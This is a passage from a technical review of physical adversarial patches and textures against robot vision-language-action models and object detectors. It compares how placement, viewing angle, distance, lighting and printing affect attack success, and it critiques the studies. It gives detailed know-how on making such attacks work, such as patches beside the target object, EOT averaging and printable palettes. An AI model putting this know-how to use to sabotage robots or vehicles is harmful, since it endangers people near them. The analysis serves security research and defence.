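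The claim is based on tests of a real robot on three tasks that involved grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The team repeated the trials three times, and the robot failed every time the patch was present. In the videos, the team saw it fail with the patch in different positions "across three qualitative trials". They don't give success rates by position or report any trials with a random print in the same places.

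Three failures are weak evidence that position makes no difference, since a patch that caused only half of all runs to fail would still produce three failures in a row one time in eight. Some of the failures could also have been ordinary ones or caused by clutter.

Other results in the same paper also cast some doubt on the claim. Larger patches did more harm: the robot's success rate fell from 79.75% when the patch covered 3% of the image to 20.75% at 10%. The paper suggests that a large patch is more likely to overlap the regions that matter for the robot's actions, which implies that position matters for small ones. Removing the reward for attracting attention barely weakened the attack, raising the robot's success rate from 61.5% to 62.5%. However, that test used the fixed positions, so the reward might still help when the patch moves around.

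Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that an attack can work from many positions, because they put their patterned sphere in a random place in each simulated run. But their results are averages over positions, so the sphere could have done great harm in some places and almost none in others.

The findings of Liu and colleagues and of Lu, Yu and colleagues can both be true because they concern different patches. Liu and colleagues computed their patch only for places under objects, and it lost much of its strength elsewhere. Lu, Yu and colleagues computed theirs for random positions, which should make it less dependent on any one position. "Insensitive" is also a loose word, since Liu and colleagues' patch did some harm in every position they tried, and three trials with it could easily have looked like insensitivity too.

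Liu and colleagues have much stronger evidence, with 400 runs per position and five models. It is unclear whether computing a patch for many positions makes it equally strong in all of them or only moderately strong in each. A direct test would put the UPA-RFAS patch by the object and in several other places, with a random patch in each place for comparison. Liu and colleagues adapted UPA-RFAS to FastWAM as a rival method, which left FastWAM with a success rate of 48.75%, but they tested it only by the object.

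Working in many positions also doesn't help a patch if its pattern doesn't affect the robot's model. *TAPDreamer* tested a UPA-RFAS patch computed for a VLA on FastWAM. The robot's success rate fell to 76.55%, only about five points below the rate with random colours.

### Getting to the position

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a physical patch attack on a VLA needs access to the scene as well as to the camera's view. How much access it needs depends on where the patch is placed.

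The most harmful patch position in Liu and colleagues' tests also requires the most access to the table. An attacker has to reach the work surface before the task starts, know which object the robot will handle, and leave a 25 cm square patch where that object will stand. The simulated attack tolerated some variation in layout. The team chose the patch's position from one reference layout of each task and then started runs from ten different layouts.

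The simulated square also had no thickness, objects and grippers passed through it, and it stayed exactly where the team had put it. A real sheet of paper can wrinkle, slide along with the object or end up under the next item someone puts down. People working at the table also look at the objects there, so they are likely to notice a print beside one.

*TRAP* (2026) studies attacks on VLAs that write out their reasoning before acting. It assumes an attacker who can stick a patch to the table or cover the table with a printed cloth. To get a reliable result, the attacker may also measure how the table's surface maps onto the camera's image and how the camera reproduces colours. These measurements require either an earlier visit to the site or a look at the camera's pictures.

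The gripper is an even better position for an attack, but harder to reach. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) pasted a patch over the gripper in a simulated wrist camera's image, covering about 2% of the picture. A real sticker, which they estimate would be 2–3 cm wide, would stay in almost the same pixels of the wrist image throughout the task. The patch eliminated 99.8% of Pi0's successes, while a random patch of the same size eliminated 3.7%. Attacking Pi0.5 required a patch twice as wide, which eliminated 99.3% of its successes.

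These results come from edited images, with no printed sticker or real robot. The attack also requires physical access to the robot. Someone with that access could disable the robot more simply, for example by covering the lens, although a small sticker might go unnoticed for longer.

An attack that requires access to the scene is harder to carry out in some settings than in others. In a fenced factory cell, mostly staff can reach the table, and keeping the work surface plain and checking it before each run would remove the positions that did most harm in Liu and colleagues' tests. A robot in a home or shop works among visitors and objects from outside, and nobody inspects the table before every task.

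On public roads, an attacker can place a pattern without entering a workspace. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers patches on billboards and bus shelters, which an attacker might place by printing a poster or gaining control of a digital display. But this attacker can only use places that already carry advertisements. They can't put the pattern under the relevant object, as they could on a table, and the road limits the distance and angle at which the vehicle passes it.

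## Viewing angle and distance

The angle and distance from which a camera sees an attack change with every frame when the camera moves. In 2017, this led one group of researchers to ask whether physical attacks would ever matter much outside the laboratory. The main response was expectation over transformation (EOT).

### What tilt and distance take away

Moving a flat print further away shrinks it equally in both directions, as the pixel formula describes. Tilting it squeezes it in one direction only, an effect called foreshortening. When a print turns through an angle θ away from the camera,

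width in the image ≈ width when facing the camera × cos θ

A print looks narrower as the viewing angle moves away from head-on, slowly at first and then quickly. It keeps 87% of its apparent width at 30°, 71% at 45°, 50% at 60° and only 17% at 80°. The angle depends on where the camera is mounted. An overhead camera views a sheet on the table almost head-on, but a camera looking down from 30° above the horizontal views it 60° from head-on.

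The area of a print in the image is therefore roughly proportional to cos θ ÷ distance², where θ is the print's tilt away from facing the camera. At 1 m, the 18 cm square from the bottle trial fills 1.7% of the model's image when it faces the camera. Tilting it by 60° reduces that to about 0.85%, as would moving it back to 1.4 m. Han and colleagues found that patches of that size did only modest harm in simulator tests.

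Tilt also distorts the pattern because the near edge looks longer than the far one, by about 17% for the same square at 1 m and 60°. The square appears as a narrow trapezoid, so enlarging it would not restore the pattern the attacker computed.

Fine detail is lost first as distance or tilt increases. Each pixel averages the light from a small area of the print, about 6 mm across at 1 m and 18 mm at 3 m for the example camera and a 224-pixel model input. A pair of light and dark stripes must span at least two pixels to appear correctly, so pairs narrower than about 12 mm at 1 m, or 37 mm at 3 m, blur into a flat tone or turn into false, coarser stripes. At a tilt of 60°, these limits double in the direction in which the print looks narrower.

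### Why a pattern made for one view fails at another

For small changes, the effect of a pattern on a model's output is roughly a sum over pixels:

change in output ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here δᵢ is the change in pixel i, and gᵢ is how strongly the output responds to that pixel. The attacker gives each δᵢ the same sign as its gᵢ, so every term in the sum is positive. When the camera moves, the same colours land on different pixels, which have different values of g. Some terms become negative, and the sum falls towards the small total that random colours would give.

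This sum is only a crude guide for printed patches, which use large changes, but alignment is still a problem. Alignment matters less for patterns with broad areas of colour, because a shift of a pixel or two leaves most pixels the same colour. These patterns also keep more of their content when the print is far away.

### The dispute of 2017

By 2017 researchers had shown that an adversarial image could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but they had taken the photographs at close range and nearly straight on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's camera captures a road sign from many distances and angles.

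The researchers photographed 100 stop signs and altered each photograph with three standard methods to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel in one step, the iterative method takes many smaller steps, and L-BFGS searches more slowly for smaller changes. The researchers printed the altered images on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. Because the prints were so small, these distances were equivalent to standing a few metres from a real sign.

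| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger methods roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 m, but no method made a noticeable difference at 1.5 m. YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so an attack had fewer detections to prevent, but a strong one should still have pushed the rate well below 28%.

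A smaller test suggests that distance does not always protect against altered signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues altered 30 more signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, then showed the prints to YOLO. With the fast sign method, YOLO detected 47% of the altered prints at 0.5 m and 7% at 1.5 m, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered prints. They attribute this to coarser patterns, which show up better from further away. The difference at 1.5 m is only about seven signs, so the evidence is weak, but it fits their view that a pattern works best at one particular distance.

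They then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The only clear error was in two frames, where YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. Their evidence on angle was much weaker. In one close-up test, YOLO labelled a print a toilet from one angle and a stop sign from every other, but the team acknowledged that this was only a simple experiment.

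The study's main weakness is that nobody had designed these patterns to survive a change of view. The team also admitted that much of their attack on YOLO was directed at irrelevant parts of the output. Lu, Sibai and colleagues left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from "many or most viewing conditions", despite their paper's final-sounding title. If not, they wrote, such attacks might prove a curiosity. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) gives a blunter version of the debate, in which some researchers had concluded that physical attacks were not feasible at all.

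### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such patterns exist, at least for image classifiers. Their method, EOT, looks for the altered image or texture x′ that maximises

E over t from T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

In this formula, x is the original, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and P is the probability the classifier assigns to y. T is a chosen range of viewing conditions, t is one condition drawn at random from it, and E is the average over all draws. The distance d measures how different the altered and original versions look, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets.

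No program can compute the average over every possible view, so for three-dimensional objects the program uses 40 simulated views at a time, keeps swapping in new ones, and adjusts the colours in the direction that helps the attack most on average. This removes pixel effects that need exact alignment and keeps those that many views share.

In simulation, the method altered 1,000 flat images, and the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 96.4% of random views. The average was 83.4% across 200 combinations of a three-dimensional object and a wrong label. The team then had two objects 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each from various sides. The classifier labelled a turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time.

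#### What EOT costs

A wider range of views generally needs a larger change to the surface. By the paper's measure, the colour changes were about a hundred times as large for the simulated objects, which could turn freely, as for the flat images, which turned by at most 22.5°. If the range is too wide, there may be no pattern that works across all of it. The pattern is not guaranteed to work from a view outside the chosen range, or from any particular view inside it, because it can succeed on average and still fail at a few angles.

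The choice of range also makes the turtle only a partial answer to the sceptics, who had mainly tested distance, moving the camera three times as far from the print. When Athalye and colleagues computed their textures, they let the objects face any way but varied the simulated camera's distance only from 2.5 to 3 units. For the flat images, they varied the size from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original. In a later paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), the sceptics accept that such objects fool a classifier from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance".

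### Stop signs in front of detectors

The other gap was between classifiers and detectors. A classifier only has to name the main object in a picture, whereas a detector has to find objects of any size anywhere in a scene. Evtimov and colleagues had used posters and stickers to alter stop signs so that they fooled classifiers from several distances and angles, including from a moving car. In October 2017 the sceptics replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*.

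Sceptics ran YOLO and a second common detector, Faster R-CNN, on Evtimov and colleagues' own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The sceptics attributed this to Evtimov and colleagues having cut each sign out of the picture and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Close cropping makes a distant sign fill the frame like a near one, which removes much of the variation that the attack was supposed to survive. A detector draws its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing.

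This was a fair criticism of the earlier experiment, but Evtimov and colleagues had computed their signs against classifiers, so the signs' failure against YOLO was weak evidence of how signs computed against YOLO would perform. The sceptics claimed only that there was not yet any evidence that a physical object could fool a detector.

A pattern that works over a range of distances and two viewing angles must make the network repeat the same mistake throughout a three-dimensional family of views. Lu, Sibai and colleagues also asked why a network's errors would be so consistent. One possible answer is that training on objects seen from many sides teaches a network to respond similarly to different views, even when its response is wrong. They thought that this needed compelling evidence. The printed turtle provides some, though only for a classifier.

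#### The results of 2018

Much of Evtimov's team later designed signs to fool a detector, YOLO v2, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They simulated the sign at random positions and rotations in the image because YOLO v2 makes separate predictions for each cell of a 19 by 19 grid. They also smoothed the pattern after finding that pixelated versions worked less well from farther away. They then filmed the signs, starting 30 feet (9 m) away and stopping when no part of the sign was in view.

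*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the range to 25 m with stickers computed against the newer YOLO v3. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. The Faster R-CNN rows use the signs that Eykholt and colleagues computed for YOLO v2.

| Attack | Detector | Furthest distance | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | YOLO v2 | 9 m | 85.6% | 72.5% |
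| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v2 | 9 m | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | Faster R-CNN | 9 m | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | Faster R-CNN | 9 m | 58.9% | 18.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v3 | 25 m | 92.4% | 53% |

These results showed that a printed sign could make a detector miss it in most frames as the camera moved closer. They also weakened the argument that a majority vote across frames would still detect the sign, since Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that YOLO v2 missed their signs in most frames even outdoors. With Faster R-CNN, however, a majority vote would still have detected the signs outdoors, because that detector found them in 60% of frames with the poster and 81% with the stickers.

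That study's tables give no results for an unaltered sign, and detectors miss some signs even without an attack. By the same measure, the unaltered A4 prints of 2017 would have scored 72% at 1.5 m. The real baseline was probably far lower, because a full-size sign less than 9 m away is much easier to detect. For Faster R-CNN outdoors, it can hardly have been much above the 18.9% that the stickers achieved.

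Distance also matters on a road because a car needs room to brake. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of about 20 m for a car travelling at 60 km/h. If an attack worked only within 9 m, such a car would already have seen the sign and started to brake. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an openly visible attack on Faster R-CNN, had a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues report that its tests reached 12 m, but that it worked only at angles up to 15° within 6 m and up to 30° within 3 m.

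#### When a steeper angle helps the attacker

Zhao and colleagues filmed their signs outdoors at 0°, 30°, 45° and 60° and found them easier to hide from the side. YOLO v3 missed the signs in an average of 60% of frames from straight ahead and 83% at 60°. It also missed more signs at 20–25 m (89%) than at 10–15 m (70%).

The team attributes the effect of distance to the detector, which is worse at recognising small signs anyway. They don't accept the same explanation for angle, because YOLO v3 detected an untouched sign almost as well from the side as from the front. Tilt may remove some detail from both the sign and the pattern, so that less interference is enough to hide the sign.

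By contrast, a poster meant to make the detector report a nonexistent stop sign worked on a cloudy day in over 98% of frames at every angle at distances of 5 to 10 m, then weakened as the distance and angle grew. The attack works only if the detector picks up enough detail from the poster, and tilt and distance both reduce that detail. Steep angles therefore protect a robot against only some attacks.

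Zhao and colleagues also found that their attack worked better when they simulated the scene more realistically. When they used random views and random backgrounds, which is close to plain EOT, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 31% of frames filmed from straight ahead at 5–25 m. Using backgrounds in which stop signs really occur raised this to 53%, and disrupting the network's intermediate calculations as well raised it to 60%.

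The 53% outdoors is an average over a whole video, and the misses were not spread evenly. In the 100-frame stretch at more than 10 m where the stickers worked best, about three seconds of film, they succeeded over 93% of the time. A majority vote over those frames would have missed the sign at a distance that mattered for braking. In another test, filmed with a phone inside a moving car, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 60–75% of frames at 6 and 30 km/h. The team ran the detector on the recordings, so no car acted on its output.

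### Flat patches and patterned objects on a robot arm

In their soup-can simulation, Lee and colleagues also measured how much a flat patch weakens as the wrist camera's angle to it grows. They compared their textured mustard bottle with a flat pattern on top of a thin slab, and computed both patterns the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of shape better than most.

The table gives results for some of the angle ranges, along with the foreshortened width at the middle of each range. "Lured" means the robot went to the attack object, and "failed" means it didn't reach the can.

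| Viewing angle | Width left | Patch: lured | Bottle: lured | Patch: failed | Bottle: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 100% | 73% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| 30–40° | 82% | 46.4% | 64% | 65% | 74% |
| 50–60° | 57% | 27% | 51% | 51.8% | 62% |
| 60–70° | 42% | 15% | 40% | 48.8% | 55% |
| 70–90° | 17% | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |

As the viewing angle increased, the patch's success at luring the robot fell faster than its apparent width. At 60–70° it kept 42% of its width but only about a fifth of its success, which is consistent with tilt distorting a pattern as well as shrinking it. The bottle did better at every angle, but its success also fell by more than half.

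The robot's failure rate fell much less, with 44% of runs still failing when the patch was nearly edge-on. The angle probably refers to the start of a run, so the camera may have had a better view later. Lee and colleagues also didn't test a plain slab, so some failures may have come from the presence of an unfamiliar slab rather than the pattern on it.

The texture lured the gripper more often from farther away, in 97% of runs that started 69–80 cm from the bottle compared with 62% of those that started 25–36 cm away. This happened even though the texture changed the robot's movement at each step about a third less from the longer distance. A likely explanation is that a longer approach gives small errors more time to add up and the robot more time to turn away from the can before reaching it.

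In the same tests, how well a pattern computed for many distances worked depended on the order in which the views were used. When the team drew views from all distances together, the texture lured the robot in 74% of runs on average. The average rose to 80% when they started with distant views and gradually moved closer, and fell to 67% in the reverse order. Lee and colleagues explain that only coarse features are visible from afar, so starting with distant views sets those features first and lets the near views add detail. In the reverse order, training on the distant views last blurs the detail.

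When the attack object was moved while the real robot's arm was reaching, the arm failed in 60% of trials in one setting and 50% in the other. These failure rates were 10 to 17 percentage points lower than when the object stayed still.

### Textures on the object the robot must handle

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of patches and textures on VLAs. They put a computed texture on the object the robot has to pick up, so the pattern turns with the object and comes closer as the gripper approaches.

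The simulator they used, LIBERO, can't calculate how a change in an object's colours would alter the robot's actions, so they drew the object in a second graphics program that can and pasted the result into the simulator's picture of the scene. At each step, the second program matched the object's position and the camera's viewpoint to those in the simulator. Without this matching, the finished texture made OpenVLA fail in 65.8% of runs instead of 88.1%, so computing a texture for slightly wrong views evidently weakens it considerably.

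The method also averages over several camera views at each moment and gives more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly, such as the grasp. For physical use, the team added EOT with random changes in object pose, viewpoint, distance and image quality. The table shows average task failure rates over four groups of simulated tasks, with a random-noise texture as the unoptimised control.

| Robot model | Normal object | Random texture | Computed texture |
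|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| Pi0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| Pi0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

An odd-looking object clearly explains little of the harm. The computed colours account for most of it in all four models.

#### Changing the view in simulation

Chen and colleagues then compared their texture with the flat patch from the 2024 paper by Wang, Han and colleagues. In the simulator's normal view, the patch made the robot fail every run. The robot's failure rate fell to 67.4% when they changed the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the object. With the texture, the failure rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% when they changed the camera angle or the object's rotation or position.

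Chen and colleagues call flat patches "highly brittle", which is too strong for these numbers. If the robot was running OpenVLA, as seems likely from the 88.1%, it failed about 24% of the time without an attack. In that case, the patch kept just over half of its effect after either change. The true figure could be lower, because an unfamiliar camera angle may make the robot fail more often even without a patch, and the comparison doesn't separate those failures from the ones the patch caused.

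Turning a camera by 10° makes a patch that was facing it look less than 2% narrower, while turning it by 60° makes the patch look half as wide. The paper's main text doesn't report how far the team turned the camera or the objects, so a robot's owner can't use the drop from 100% to 67.4% to work out which angles are safe.

#### The trial on a real arm

The team ran the physical test on a Franka arm with one ordinary colour camera. They 3D-printed the objects for several pick-and-place tasks, and copies of them with the computed texture, then ran each task 100 times. The patch made the arm fail in 40.8–50.8% of runs. A patch computed with EOT raised the failure rate to 49.8–56.6%, and the texture raised it to 66.8–67.6%.

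The trial measured these ranges by shifting positions, which changes the viewing angle a little, rather than by turning the camera through a set of angles. It mainly tested whether an attack still works when positions differ slightly from what the attacker expected. The evidence on large changes of angle therefore comes from the simulator.

The main text also doesn't give the arm's failure rate without an attack, and the estimate of the patch's effect depends heavily on that rate. The two unattacked failure rates from the bottle and toy-tiger trials can serve as examples. If the Franka arm normally failed 28% of the time, the plain patch added 13 to 23 percentage points to the failure rate and the texture added about 39. If it normally failed 42% of the time, the patch added at most 9 points and perhaps nothing, while the texture added about 25.

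The ranking of the attacks doesn't depend on that missing figure. The texture's failure rate was at least 16 points above the plain patch's and at least 10 points above the EOT patch's. Averaging over views with EOT raised the patch's failure rate by roughly 6 to 9 points, closing only part of the gap with the texture.

Chen and colleagues were comparing their own method, the texture, with a rival's patch, so they had more reason to tune the texture carefully. The texture is also always on the object the robot has to grasp, while the patch lies elsewhere in the scene, and Liu and colleagues found that a pattern did the most harm right next to that object. Some of the texture's advantage may therefore come from its placement rather than its tolerance of different views.

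Lee and colleagues were also promoting their own method, but they computed their slab and bottle in the same way and still found that the bottle held up better at steep angles. Together, the two studies make it likely that covering an object helps an attack survive changes of view. Covering an object is also harder for the attacker, who has to get a specially made copy of the right object into the robot's task instead of leaving a print nearby.

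## Lighting, printing and the camera

An attacker chooses a pattern's colours on a computer, but the printer, paper, lighting and camera each change them before they reach the robot's model. These changes can weaken the pattern even when it is fully visible, well placed and facing the camera directly.

### From the file to the pixel

Printers can reproduce only some of the colours a screen can show, and they print the rest as the nearest colour available. Each printed colour has a reflectance, the fixed fraction of the light falling on it that it reflects. Glossy paper also acts as a weak mirror, producing glare that has the lamp's colour rather than the ink's. This glare adds about the same amount of light to dark and pale areas.

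The camera gathers this light for a short time, the exposure, and turns it into a number for each of red, green and blue:

recorded pixel = f(exposure × (light × reflectance + glare))

The function f is the camera's response. It brightens dark tones relative to pale ones. The largest value in an ordinary image is 255, so the camera records anything brighter as 255, which is called clipping.

Suppose a pattern uses a pale ink that reflects 60% of the light and a dark ink that reflects 20%. Light and exposure both equal 1, and pixel values follow a common approximation, f(v) = 255 × v^(1/2.2), with v capped at 1.

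| Condition | Pale ink | Dark ink | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 202 | 123 | 79 |
| Shadow, a quarter of the light | 108 | 65 | 43 |
| Mild glare (0.3) | 243 | 186 | 57 |
| Four times the light | 255 | 230 | 25 |
| Strong glare (0.8) | 255 | 255 | 0 |

The shadow removes nearly half of the contrast, but the pale ink still reflects three times as much light into the camera as the dark ink, so a longer exposure can restore the contrast. Automatic exposure usually adjusts for the whole scene, however, so it barely corrects for a shadow that falls only on the print. Clipping does more lasting damage than shadow, because no later adjustment can separate two colours recorded as the same value.

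Coloured light changes the camera's red, green and blue channels by different amounts. Under a lamp that emits almost no blue, blue ink looks nearly black. White balance rescales the channels so that white objects look white, which corrects a mild tint but can't recover a colour missing from the light.

Dim light also causes blur, because the camera needs a longer exposure. A wrist camera moving sideways at half a metre per second travels 17 mm during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. For the example camera at 1 m, that smears each point of the print across nearly three pixels of the model's image. Compressing and shrinking the image then removes more of the fine detail. *Ti-Patch* (2024), a study of patches against software that rates video quality, lists compression among the factors that can alter a printed patch's effect.

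### What the printer takes away

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied decals on vehicle roofs that stop a drone's vision system from recognising the vehicle. To measure the range of colours one printer could reproduce, they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The colours lost 46% of their saturation on average, and the median error was 14.4 on a scale where a colour difference of about 1 is just visible.

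Errors that large can ruin an attack unless the attacker allows for them. *TRAP* reports that a patch computed only on screen generally loses its effect once printed. An older remedy is the non-printability score, which the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) traces to Sharif and colleagues. It penalises each colour in a pattern by its squared distance from the nearest printable colour. *DOEPatch* (2023), which describes a pattern printed on a T-shirt, reports that the score greatly reduced colour loss. Shrestha and colleagues point out that such scores usually rely on a generic list of colours instead of measurements from the printer in use.

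To measure how much limiting patches to printable colours weakens an attack, researchers computed patches with identical settings except for the available colours. Some patches used evenly spaced screen colours, and others used only colours the printer could produce. The researchers pasted both kinds into simulated aerial images and counted how often a model missed a vehicle that it had detected in the unaltered image.

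The printable patches were often no weaker. They did better against three of six models that label every pixel with one of a fixed set of classes, raising the success rate from 65.5% to 77.5% in the clearest case. Success fell from 55% to 43% against a model that takes its classes as text, and fell slightly against two of four object detectors.

Further tests suggested that the choice of hues matters more than their number. Palettes of 3 to 32 inks showed no consistent trend. Three random palettes with as many colours as the printer's, designed to match its lightness and saturation, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. The team computed only one patch per palette, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

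A limited range of inks therefore gives a defender little protection against an attacker who plans for it. However, the images were simulated, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a printer's colour errors would weaken the attack. When the team required a smaller decal to use printable colours, be coarse enough to see from altitude and resemble an ordinary design, its success against one model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

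### A printed patch under a lamp

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) ran the clearest test of light on its own in *Breaking the Illusion*. They lit a fixed indoor scene, which included a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket, with a lamp they could dim and tint. They tested two printed patches against two versions of the YOLO detector. The "global" patch sat beside the objects and was meant to suppress detections, while the "local" patch partly covered one object and was meant to hide it.

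The team fixed the camera's exposure to suit a dim scene and varied the light from 4 to 61 lux (a lit office typically has several hundred). The global patch worked about as well in dim light as in normal light, but when the light was bright enough to clip the image, the detector scored as well with the patch as without it. This fits the worked example, where quadrupling the light reduces contrast more than cutting it to a quarter. When the team changed the brightness digitally instead, a pasted copy of the patch worked equally well at every level.

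The local patch mostly worked better in bright light. YOLO's confidence in detecting a person shown in a picture in the scene fell from 0.63 at 4 lux to 0.01 at 61 lux. For the tennis racket, however, it rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch had fewer bright reflections, but this wouldn't explain the racket result, and they call for more tests.

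The team reports confidence scores for the objects without the local patch only in normal light, so some of the drop in the person's score may have come from bright light washing out the image rather than from the patch. The global patch's failure in bright light is easier to interpret because the team compared it with the same scene without a patch.

The global patch also worked poorly under coloured light with hues from about 200° to 300° on the colour wheel, roughly blue to magenta, although YOLO did equally well at every hue when there was no patch. Computer imitations of coloured light were misleading. In one example, the team fitted brightness, contrast, hue and saturation to match a real photograph, but the imitation still made the attack look much stronger than it was. With the patch present, YOLO's average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, was 0.14 in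 the imitation and 0.40 in the real scene.

In edited images, heavy blurring removed the patch's influence, but reducing the number of colours barely weakened it. The colour result agrees with the drone study's finding that the number of inks matters little.

### Real light on thousands of road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, covered a much wider range of lighting, but with digital patches. They took 14,651 traffic signs from real street photographs and drew a patch onto each at the sign's own angle. They then adjusted the patch to the light on that sign:

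relit patch = α × patch + β

α sets the contrast and β sets the brightness. The team estimated both from the sign's darker and paler pixels. In the pixel formula, α corresponds to exposure × light and β to exposure × glare, with the camera's curved response approximated by a straight line. The team checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 of the 255 levels.

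For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler test, common in earlier work, that put drawn signs at random places on photographs. The table shows how often a patch made the detector miss or mislabel a sign it had recognised without the patch. The small patch was 10 inches (25 cm) square, and the large one was a pair of 10 by 20 inch rectangles.

| Detector | Small, drawn signs | Small, real signs | Large, drawn signs | Large, real signs |
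|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test made the small patch appear roughly twice as successful. Lighting accounted for much of the gap. When Hingun and colleagues left out the relighting step, the attack's success rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

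An unadjusted patch keeps its full contrast and often looks too bright for the sign around it. The 14 to 23 point difference therefore measures how much a test overstates an attack when it leaves out lighting, not how much a patch weakens between noon and dusk. The method also applies one lighting adjustment to the whole patch, so it can't represent a shadow or highlight that crosses only part of the print.

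Using a form of EOT that randomly varied the colours while computing the patch didn't help the attacker much. Faster R-CNN missed 15.5–16.1% of signs with these patches, compared with 15.4% with an ordinary small patch. Training the detectors on patched signs had a much larger effect, cutting the small patch's success rate to between 0.1% and 12.7%. The large patch still succeeded more than half the time against two of the three retrained detectors.

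#### Why the drone study ranks light lower

In the simulated drone images, lighting seemed to matter less than the camera's angle and height. Against one model, the printable decal succeeded in 17.4% of cases in morning light, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening. Success fell from 28.9% to zero as the camera moved from overhead to a steep slant, and from 69.1% to 3.6% as it climbed from below 30 m to above 50 m.

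The two rankings don't contradict each other. *REAP* compared patches with and without any adjustment for light, and its simplified geometry still placed the patch on the sign at about the right size. Shrestha and colleagues compared only three kinds of clear daylight but a very wide range of angles and altitudes. Neither study covers a robot arm working indoors under a mix of lamplight and daylight.

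Shrestha and colleagues also photographed two model cars in three kinds of lighting, with and without printed decals. They took the two pictures in each pair seconds apart from the same position, so the light was nearly identical. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated altitudes, a detector found the car in both pictures every time. With so few pairs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% (at 95% confidence), so the trial doesn't rule out the 12.1% seen in simulation. It also can't show which lighting favours the attack, since the decal failed in all three.

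### How often robots fail without a computed attack

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched for ordinary physical conditions that make robot arms fail. They tested four VLAs in simulation, separately varying the rotation of important objects, the lighting, and the position of a picture on the table. The pictures were everyday images such as barcodes, rather than computed patterns.

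For the light, they simulated a lamp whose brightness fades with distance from a centre c:

added light at point z = I × exp(−‖z − c‖² ÷ 2σ²)

The search could change the centre, spread σ and intensity I, within limits that prevented a completely white or black image. It tried ten settings at a time for up to 50 rounds, moving each new batch towards the settings that had done the most harm. It scored harm by how far the robot's actions differed from its normal ones, with a large bonus if the task failed.

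The table gives average failure rates over four groups of tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for random settings and the second for the worst settings found.

| Robot model | Normal scene | Object rotation | Lighting | Picture position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
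| Pi0.5 | 4% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

Rotation did the most harm, but some of that harm may not come from vision. The search allowed any orientation, and a cup lying on its side is harder to grasp even if the robot sees it clearly.

The effect of lighting differs greatly between models. A badly placed lamp made OpenVLA fail in nearly two-thirds of runs, while Pi0.5's performance barely dropped even under the worst lighting the search found. Random lighting better represents ordinary working conditions, and it lowered Pi0.5's success rate by only one percentage point.

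The worst settings were also quite specific. In one group of tasks, Pi0.5 failed 75% of the time with the picture in the worst positions. Spreading the positions ten times as widely reduced that rate to 17%. Retraining Pi0.5 on the worst cases roughly halved its failure rates for lighting and pictures, and its failure rate in normal scenes rose only from 4% to 5%.

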